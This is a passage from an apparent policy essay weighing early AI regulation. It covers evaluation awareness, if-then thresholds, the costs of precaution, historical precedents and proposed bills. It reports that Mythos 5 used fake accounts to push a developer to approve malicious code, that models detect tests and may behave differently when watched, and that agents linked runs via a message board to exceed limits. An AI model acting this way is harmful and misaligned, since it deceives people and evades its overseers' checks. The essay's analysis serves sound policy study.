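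Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so no university can build its own copy to study, and companies have more capable systems in house than any they sell. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. An internal team could read the full text, but the company removed some passages from the public version because they might help people misuse the model, and others because they were commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be good, but a legislator can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues therefore ask policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

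### Models that notice the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model was convinced of this, or that considering the possibility changed its behaviour.

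Anthropic's own figures are more relevant to that question. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had a second AI system judge whether awareness of being tested had affected a real choice. The answer was yes in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

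This uncertainty has already produced a dispute that the available evidence can't settle. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the newer models realise they are in a test. The danger has shrunk if training is the reason, but it may only have become harder to see if the models are recognising the test.

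*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that thinks everyone in a test is simulated may see no harm in attacking them. But in reruns, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

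### Could any result count against the danger?

Sceptics can object that, on this advice, misbehaviour in a test counts as evidence of danger, while good behaviour may only mean that the model noticed the test. No result could then show that a model is safe, and a claim that no test could refute cannot guide law, because it would justify any rule forever. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint, that forecasters have no past data against which to check their estimates.

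The objection succeeds against the claim that some AI system will one day escape human control. No experiment in 2026 could refute that claim, so no one could argue against a statute based on it alone. The objection is weaker against claims about a particular model, because good behaviour in a test is some evidence of safety if people know how often the test catches bad behaviour.

Suppose 5 per cent of models have a dangerous flaw and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 95 per cent of flawed models, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If it catches only 10 per cent, because most flawed models detect the test and act safely during it, the chance falls only to about 4.5 per cent. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a flaw when the test catches most flawed models, but almost worthless when it misses most of them.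 Researchers can estimate how good a test is by training flaws into some models and counting how many of those flaws their colleagues find. The estimate will probably be too favourable, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but it gives sceptics something to check.

Sceptics who say that the evidence is insufficient should be able to say what evidence would suffice. Casado did not, so it is now hard to tell whether events have met his condition. An attack that no human directed looks like a new class of risk, but one could also call it ordinary hacking with a new tool. Supporters of early rules should likewise say which results would lead them to relax a rule.

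### Triggers agreed in advance

Both sides could make those statements in a single document listing the evidence that would trigger each measure. Bommasani and colleagues proposed such a blueprint in 2024, and policymakers already use the method in fiscal policy and disaster planning. Commitments of the form "if this is found, then that follows" let people agree on a response without agreeing on a forecast. Suppose a halt on releases would cost 10, an invented figure, and would apply only if a test showed that a model had a dangerous ability. Someone who thinks the chance of that is 5 per cent expects the commitment to cost 0.5. Someone who thinks it is 80 per cent expects it to cost 8 but also expects to need it, so both could sign.

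In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, though Bengio and colleagues find that the documents differ in the dangers they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model reaches one.

The commitments often fail when a developer must decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi examines Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for biological danger. The model's scores had risen moderately, but thezvi could not tell what higher score would have counted, and doubts that the method would catch a decisive step in advance. If each model improves only slightly on the last, none may ever appear to be the one that crossed the threshold.

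The companies also judge their own models. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold related to such research, a decision that thezvi strongly disputes. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, so Anthropic's decision may have been defensible. But Anthropic had a large financial interest in the outcome, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A company can also rewrite a commitment that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

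A statute could fix the thresholds and give the decision to somebody else, but it would still have to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a system's ability doubles every *d* months and the rule takes effect *m* months after the trigger. Ability grows by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup> in that time, so the trigger has to be at or below 1/2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup> of the dangerous level. The table uses the two rates discussed earlier for the length of tasks AI can complete.

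| Months until the rule takes effect | Trigger, if ability doubles every 7 months | Trigger, if ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% of the dangerous level | 84% |
| 12 | 30% | 13% |
| 26 | 8% | 1% |

Danger does not rise in proportion to task length, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, they show why a trigger is of little use without a fast response. If officials can act within a month, they can wait until a system is nearly dangerous. If they need 26 months, as the EU did between signing the AI Act and gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, they have to set the trigger so low that harmless systems will activate it, and the compromise becomes the early rule its supporters hoped to avoid.

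Building the test also takes time. In the five months that AISI spent on Zero Energy, ability would more than double at the faster rate. AISI published its result after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a law that relied on the published result would have been too late to stop the release. AISI may have told OpenAI the result earlier, and the released model has safeguards that the tested one lacked. A law could avoid the problem by forbidding release until the test is complete, but only if a test hard enough to be informative already exists.

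Triggers also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A list written for biological weapons and hacking would not cover other kinds of harm, however serious, unless it included a general duty to report surprises and gave an official the power to act on them.

A company that loses money when its model reaches a threshold has a reason to test the model weakly, for instance by limiting the number of attempts. Lawmakers could remove that reason by reversing the trigger, so that the safeguards apply unless good tests show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Several companies did something like this voluntarily in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, so they released the models with additional safeguards rather than waiting for proof of the danger. The drawback of a reversed trigger is that some harmless models will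 have unnecessary restrictions and may refuse to answer a biologist's innocent question.

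## What acting early costs

An early rule can do harm even when it works as intended, because people may go without something useful while it applies. It can also fail to address the risk it was written for, favour companies that can afford lawyers, or give countries without the rule a lead. The case for early regulation depends on these harms being tolerable, and critics say they are not.

### Benefits that come late

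Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, wants the law to let companies innovate unless someone shows good reason to stop them. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that engineers learn mainly from failures, and that many failures appear only when people use a product. A law that forbids trials until a company proves its product safe therefore stops the company from learning how to make it safe. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify who would have used a product that was never made. Thierer prefers remedies that apply after harm occurs, such as lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law.

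He accepts precaution when the harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he puts autonomous weapons in this class. An AI system that nobody can shut down also qualifies if meeting one of these conditions is enough, since the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, however unlikely. It doesn't qualify yet if the harm must also be probable and immediate. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his test as whether a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", which suggests the stricter reading.

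Thierer quotes Wilbur Wright, who said that anyone looking for perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. But the Wright brothers mostly risked their own lives, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the OpenAI test that led to a break-in at the company. Much of aviation's growth also happened under regulation. From 1926 the US government licensed pilots and certified aircraft, partly because the industry had asked it to, hoping that safer flying would attract passengers.

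Thierer's point about old rules is harder to answer. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. The earlier model of when to act assumed a 50 per cent chance that legislators never repeal a needless rule. Raising that chance to 68 per cent increases the loss from acting early from 7.4 to 8.2 if the needless rule is a light burden, which is still less than the loss of 10 from waiting. If the rule is a heavy burden, the loss from acting early rises from 14.5 to 17.9. Many old rules are still useful, so the survey is only a rough guide to how long useless ones last.

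The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, expects companies that face conflicting rules to adopt AI more slowly, which would delay its benefits. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI laws.

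About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contractors. The government spends about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15 per cent more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use by 20 per cent, which gives a saving of 3 per cent. The other $561 billion would be tax revenue. CCIA takes Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise national output by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and assumes that the government collects 17.3 per cent of the extra output.

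The tax calculation attributes everything AI adds to the economy to the override, as if AI would add nothing if state laws remained in force. If the override instead raises AI's contribution by 20 per cent, as CCIA assumes for contractors, and the forecast already includes that increase, then only a sixth of the $561 billion, or about $94 billion, is due to the override. The total then falls to about $133 billion.

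Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the gain at up to $269 billion, using a different growth forecast. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. Neither estimate subtracts anything for harm the state laws would have prevented.

Even if this estimate were sound, it would measure the cost of having many different rules, not of having rules early. A single national law that replaced the state laws would remove the conflicts just as effectively as having no law. Several opponents of state regulation seem to accept this. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, asks for a temporary override while a national framework is developed. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* reports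 that Thierer has urged Congress to write such a framework promptly.

### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the form that precaution has taken. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that current AI regulations rest on methods developed for older systems that analyse large data sets, and that these methods don't suit language models, which come from a different kind of computing. The paper recommends case-based rules for particular applications instead of one general framework.

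The maker of a language model can't list what people will do with it, so it can't test the model for every use the way a drug company tests a pill on patients with the illness it is meant to treat. But a banking regulator knows a good deal about loans and can decide what a bank must check before letting AI refuse one.

Regulating AI by application suits present harms better than it suits AI that acts on its own. A regulator of banks or hospitals would have had no authority over OpenAI's July test, because the company had not yet sold those agents for any application. Rules for applications could still limit the damage from agents already used in banks and hospitals.

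In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out that rules for applications can be poorly targeted too. A law that treats all of insurance as high-risk covers a program that reads scanned forms as well as one that rejects claims. A law can also distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. A company that invents a good way to supervise an agent without approving each step then bears the same burden as a company that doesn't supervise at all, so it has less reason to develop such a method.

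They call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, and they don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. A US law of 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures valid. The number of registered drones rose quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. The signature law is weak evidence about restrictions because it mostly gave permission, but the drone rules did restrict what people could fly and where.

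### Who can afford to comply

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. A hypothetical outside audit costing $2 million a year would take 20 per cent of the revenue of a firm that brings in $10 million, but 0.002 per cent of the revenue of one that brings in $100 billion. The small firm may leave the market or sell itself to the large one, so a large firm can benefit from a rule even though it must also comply.

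Some of the best evidence comes from privacy law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. A week later, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

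The evidence about AI is thinner. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. This figure measures worry about conflicting laws, not the actual cost of regulation. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, replies that the costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they are trivial for much smaller companies.

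Lawmakers can exempt small developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cover only developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far more computing than most start-ups can afford. The exemption is safe only if small models are less dangerous, and Governor Newsom doubted that they are when he vetoed California's bill.

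Licences and bans on freely downloadable models raise a more serious problem because they limit who may build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products depend on a few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study the models' safety. This is a good argument against making licences the main defence, but a weak one against requiring developers to report incidents, which leaves the number of developers roughly unchanged.

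### Losing ground to China

If American developers have to wait and Chinese developers don't, China may get the best models first, along with the customers and military uses. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this objection in September 2026, and Americans for Prosperity says in its letter that even differences between state laws threaten national security. Thierer offered Europe as a warning in testimony to Congress, claiming that it "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation".

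Europe is a poor test of that claim. American companies dominated search, social networks and online retail well before the EU's privacy regulation applied in 2018, and European start-ups also had less investment and a market divided by language. The article on the New York Senate's website adds that China has far more national regulation of AI than the United States and has caught up anyway. That is a fair answer to the claim that any regulation makes a country fall behind. But many Chinese rules restrict what a model may output, and their effects don't show how much a long safety test would slow a developer down.

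The length of the delay therefore matters. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that rivals can match the most capable models within months. If a developer had a six-month lead, a duty to report incidents would barely affect it. A compulsory three-month test would halve the lead if it also delayed the developer's next model, and a one-year halt in the United States alone would erase it.

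A lead in AI also protects a country against some dangers better than others. It helps against a hostile government that would use AI for war or hacking, but if a system might act on goals nobody gave it, the country that builds it first is also the first to face that danger. A supporter of the race can answer that a careful country should build advanced AI before a careless one does. That answer works only if the leading country uses some of its lead to take precautions, and rules that require testing are one way to make sure it does.

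The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

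These meetings count against the claim that China will never discuss limits, and an incident channel could be useful even between rivals that barely trust each other. But they don't show that either government would accept a limit that required it to give something up, or that either could check whether the other was complying. As with the two competing firms, a promise to hold back means little unless breaking it would be noticed and would hurt the side that broke it.

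### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather prepare society to withstand harm, which they call resilience, than restrict what companies may release. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and distributed repairs faster, and governments did not limit access to computers. The equivalent for biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

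Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a historical warning. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened the security of the people they were meant to protect. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to escalate in the same way, because copies of capable models spread within months, and a government serious about stopping them would have to control downloads, then research, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

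This argument is persuasive about misuse, where the attacker can get a model elsewhere, but less so about AI that acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a badly behaved system would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. As they would expect, the 2026 tests exposed bad behaviour before release, but some of the harm happened during the tests.

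They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, because it needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, while an order to a few companies needs only a signature. The measures they think worth taking whatever AI turns out to be include transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, most of which a legislature would have to make binding. They therefore disagree with the precautionary argument mainly about licences and bans.

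### How often is the alarm false?

If governments that act early are usually wrong, legislators should hesitate even over cheap precautions. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) included a review of whether they are, because an earlier volume had covered only warnings that governments ignored. For that review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases that someone had called needless precautions, then compared each with later scientific reviews.

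To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted, and later evidence must have shown with high confidence, meaning at least 67 per cent, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 |
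| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The dispute was about one risk against another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner's figures don't establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". The 88 cases are a list of critics' complaints, most of them from a handful of books, and not a sample of precautionary rules, so they can't show what share of such rules proved needless. The result also depends on the 32 uncertain cases. Another 32 cases had a clear verdict on the risk (28 real and 4 false), and one in eight of those was a false alarm. If regulators had acted in all the uncertain cases and every one proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms out of 88.

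The Scientific Alliance, in a critique published by Cambridge Network, complains that Hansen and Tickner used their own judgement to decide what counts as high confidence, and that they list genetically modified (GM) crops as uncertain. The first complaint is fair, and Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But their review does show that critics of precaution often give bad examples, such as acid rain, the ozone layer and the effect of second-hand smoke on the lungs.

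A precaution that works can also look needless afterwards. An essay on anticipatory ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of biased algorithms, which have so far done less damage than the research might have led people to fear. It credits the researchers who exposed the bias early and showed how to reduce it, but someone who looked only at the damage might think they had exaggerated.

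The four false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US reluctance to approve irradiated food, extra planting of maize against a blight that did little damage, and the swine flu programme of 1976. The swine flu case is the most instructive for AI. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal, though some of these people had not been vaccinated.

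One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some officials thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill, and the case for early AI rules rests on the same worry. The stockpile would have cost nearly as much to produce, but it would have harmed nobody while the officials waited. A law that lets an official halt an AI system only on evidence resembles the stockpile.

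### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

A precaution can also be far deadlier than one that causes six cases of a nerve disease. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) examined whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes.

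They compared regions that had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. Prices rose by 33 per cent in Hokkaido, which had got 44 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, but by only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had got none. They found that households used less electricity after each increase, especially in winter, and that very cold weather then killed more people. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population, which would mean more than 4,500 for the whole country.

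They compare this with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a shorter account of the study, adds 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and still finds that the shutdown probably killed more. But the shutdown's deaths should be compared with those from the accidents it prevented, since closing the other reactors could not have saved anyone from an accident that had already happened. If another accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to save as many people as it killed. That seems very unlikely, so the criticism still holds, although counting only deaths leaves out the land and homes that an accident can make unusable.

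The lesson for AI depends on what a law stops. Japan turned off something that people already relied on, and the regions that relied on it most saw some of the largest price rises. An order to switch off the agents that run a hospital's records would be similar. Delaying the next frontier model would be different, because the hospital could keep the model it has. In that respect, the study supports restricting a dangerous technology before people depend on it.

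### Four rules made early

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for instance, might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen. At a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists replaced the pause with precautions that became stricter as the suspected danger increased. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines that were binding on the laboratories it funded. The feared dangers did not appear, and the agency began relaxing the guidelines in 1979.

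The guidelines caused some delay and awkwardness. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to use a British laboratory built for germ warfare research, because the guidelines treated human DNA as especially risky. The experiment failed. The company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover. Patients could buy the resulting insulin by 1982, so the guidelines hardly delayed that benefit, though they burdened only one of the two methods.

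In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not used them widely, though prototypes existed and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising one. Armies could still use lasers for aiming, measuring distance and disabling sensors, so they gave up little. More than 100 states have joined, and the ban has not been relaxed. Doctors already knew exactly what a laser does to an eye, so the ban is little evidence about acting under uncertainty, though it is often cited as proof that states can ban a weapon in advance.

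The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists had predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed before scientists had fully proved that CFCs caused the hole. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, governments tightened this to a near-total ban, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

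Industry found substitutes for CFCs faster than it had predicted, but some proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to cut in 2016. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The protocol came early enough to prevent these illnesses, but after the ozone layer had already been damaged.

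Since 1990, the EU has required approval before anyone releases a genetically modified (GM) plant. Critics feared allergies and the spread of genes to wild plants, but nobody had shown that an approved crop harmed human health. The EU approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later found that it had caused undue delay. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, though European livestock eat imported GM soya. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for some gene-edited plants.

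The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 per cent and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe probably gave up less than this. Labels would have let European shoppers avoid the crops, so supporters of the rules need a better argument than that shoppers did not want them.

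### What the successes had in common

Asilomar and the GM rules are the two cases in which regulators acted on a danger that nobody had observed, and in both the danger now looks smaller than people feared. The burden the rules ended up imposing depended less on the original fear than on who had the power to change them. The guidelines that followed Asilomar faded within a decade because an American agency advised by scientists could relax them when the evidence changed. Europe's GM rules are largely still in place because approvals went to a vote of national governments, many of which had voters who distrusted the crops.

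Four cases can't prove what makes an early rule succeed, but they suggest some conditions that one can look for in AI.

| Condition | Asilomar | Blinding lasers | Montreal | GM crops | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on what is restricted | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but by method and not by danger | For reports and tests, not for "dangerous agents" |
| Acceptable substitutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after some years | Ordinary crops | Older models, for most users |
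| Easy to revise | Yes | Hardly needed | Yes | No | Depends on the law |
| Breaches come to light | Partly | If armies use them | Mostly | Yes | Often not |

Of the factors that make early limits easier to accept, AI does best on the availability of substitutes. Most people could manage for some months with the models they already have, but the companies that build frontier models would find it harder to do without new ones. These companies also have shareholders who have already paid for growth, whereas the scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference had little money at stake, since Genentech was not founded until the following year. Armies want AI far more than they wanted blinding lasers.

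A legislature can make early rules easier to revise. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty, and panels of scientists report to them at least every four years. Four years would be too long for AI. At METR's older rate of progress, the tasks that AI can complete would become more than 100 times longer in that time. An AI law could use the same method with a review every few months, as long as the reviewers could loosen rules as well as tighten them.

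AI compares worst with CFCs on detection. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The gas crossed borders and anyone with the right instruments could measure it, so governments didn't have to rely on factory owners to admit it. Satellites and electricity bills can reveal a large data centre, but not what a model inside it is doing. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own machines, was slow to notice what its agents were doing.

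## Rules that could apply in advance

A law that applies before AI can act on its own has to identify the systems it covers without waiting for them to cause harm. Legislators do this with a *trigger*, a measurable fact that brings a system under the law. The trigger may be the computing power used to train the system, its autonomy, the damage it could do, or its use. Even a strict law has no effect on systems its trigger misses, and several 2026 proposals would miss important ones.

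### Computing power

Developers know roughly how much computing a model will need before they train it, so a law based on computing can apply before the model exists. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold relates to agency only indirectly, through the assumptions that more computing makes a model more capable and that greater capability brings dangerous abilities, including the ability to act alone.

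This assumption is weakening. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the bill, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, one model above the compute threshold, but its safety framework has to cover only its models above that threshold. The framework would therefore not have had to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even if one larger model had made the company a frontier developer.

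The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. It doesn't mention the computing a large model uses to write training data for a smaller one. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the Act requires that official to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it because they let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year (a hypothetical rate), matching a model trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take an eighth as many in three years, and the Act would not cover the new model.

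A lower threshold would catch such models along with many harmless ones. Congress could instead apply the duties to everything a large developer builds. The bill already reserves its heavier duties for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and that spending test alone would almost certainly have covered every Claude model. The test would miss a small firm that cheaply improved someone else's powerful model.

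### Autonomy

Takayuki Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that training thresholds leave out the computing an agent uses while it runs, the source of much of its ability. He would regulate agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. This trigger is close to the danger that motivates the precautionary argument, and it assumes only behavioural agency.

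A simple limit on the number of actions would be easy to evade. If a law allowed an agent 50 actions without human approval, the agent could leave a note for a second agent, and together they could take 100. OpenAI's agents did something similar on their message board. A law could count linked runs as one, but someone would have to notice the link, which OpenAI was slow to do with its own agents.

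In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring a system's agency by how rigidly it holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how long its goals persist. They would estimate these from the model's internal activity. A regulator could then set a ceiling for all systems and a stricter one for sensitive fields, and insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. This trigger comes closest to the disputed part of the second premise, whether a system's goals last from one task to the next. But the measurements would have to be accurate across models that companies train in very different ways, and nobody has yet shown that they would be. A regulator also couldn't take the final measurement until training ended, so the ceiling would be easier to apply to a system's use than to its creation.

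Europe's official advisers want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for AI deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors set out this position in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026. They accept that lower-risk applications may advance faster. They also recommend that Europe learn to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, enforce the AI Act effectively and study near misses as well as accidents.

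Adding reversibility is sensible, but the advice isn't binding. Its abstract also doesn't specify how much autonomy counts as high, so a legislator who wanted to follow it would still have to choose a measure.

### Power over public authorities

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament, drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI, that defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. Under ControlAI's undated draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to defeat, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't rely on a theory of intelligence or require the system to have goals of its own, so a system that overthrew the government on its owner's orders would meet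 it.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, so a prosecutor relying on this definition alone might have to wait until a system had defeated one. The draft therefore adds earlier triggers, which it calls precursor skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, each with little human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering their training data. If their work materially improved one anyway, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. The draft also forbids letting AI do AI research largely by itself.

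The leading developers have already met these triggers. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network, and companies openly use AI to speed up AI research. The law would therefore stop much current work, including work on models that help defenders find security flaws, even though it sounds like a ban on a future machine. ControlAI's supporters can answer that a ban which starts only when superintelligence exists would be useless, and they are right if the danger is what they believe it to be. But they would then have to justify the loss of benefits from halting present systems.

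The draft's requirement that the minister justify precautions to Parliament is worth copying, even for people who reject the ban. Before prescribing precautions, the minister would have to state how the danger could arise, how each precaution would reduce it, and why the precautions restrict no more than necessary. The minister would also have to review this statement at least every six months. The required explanation is close to the knowledge condition suggested earlier, a described mechanism with some evidence for its steps.

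### Use

In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Such laws don't depend on whether AI has agency, and a legislature can narrow or repeal one without affecting the rest of the industry. They would have helped with Character.AI, but they do little about a system that nobody has yet put to use.

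### From disclosure to a ban

Rules also differ in strength, from a duty to publish documents to a prison sentence for building the wrong system.

| Rule | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 |
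| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, audits, obedience to emergency orders | Introduced 23 July 2026, not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to shut systems down | Introduced 23 July 2026, not enacted |
| S. 2938 | Join a federal testing programme before release | Introduced 2025, not enacted |
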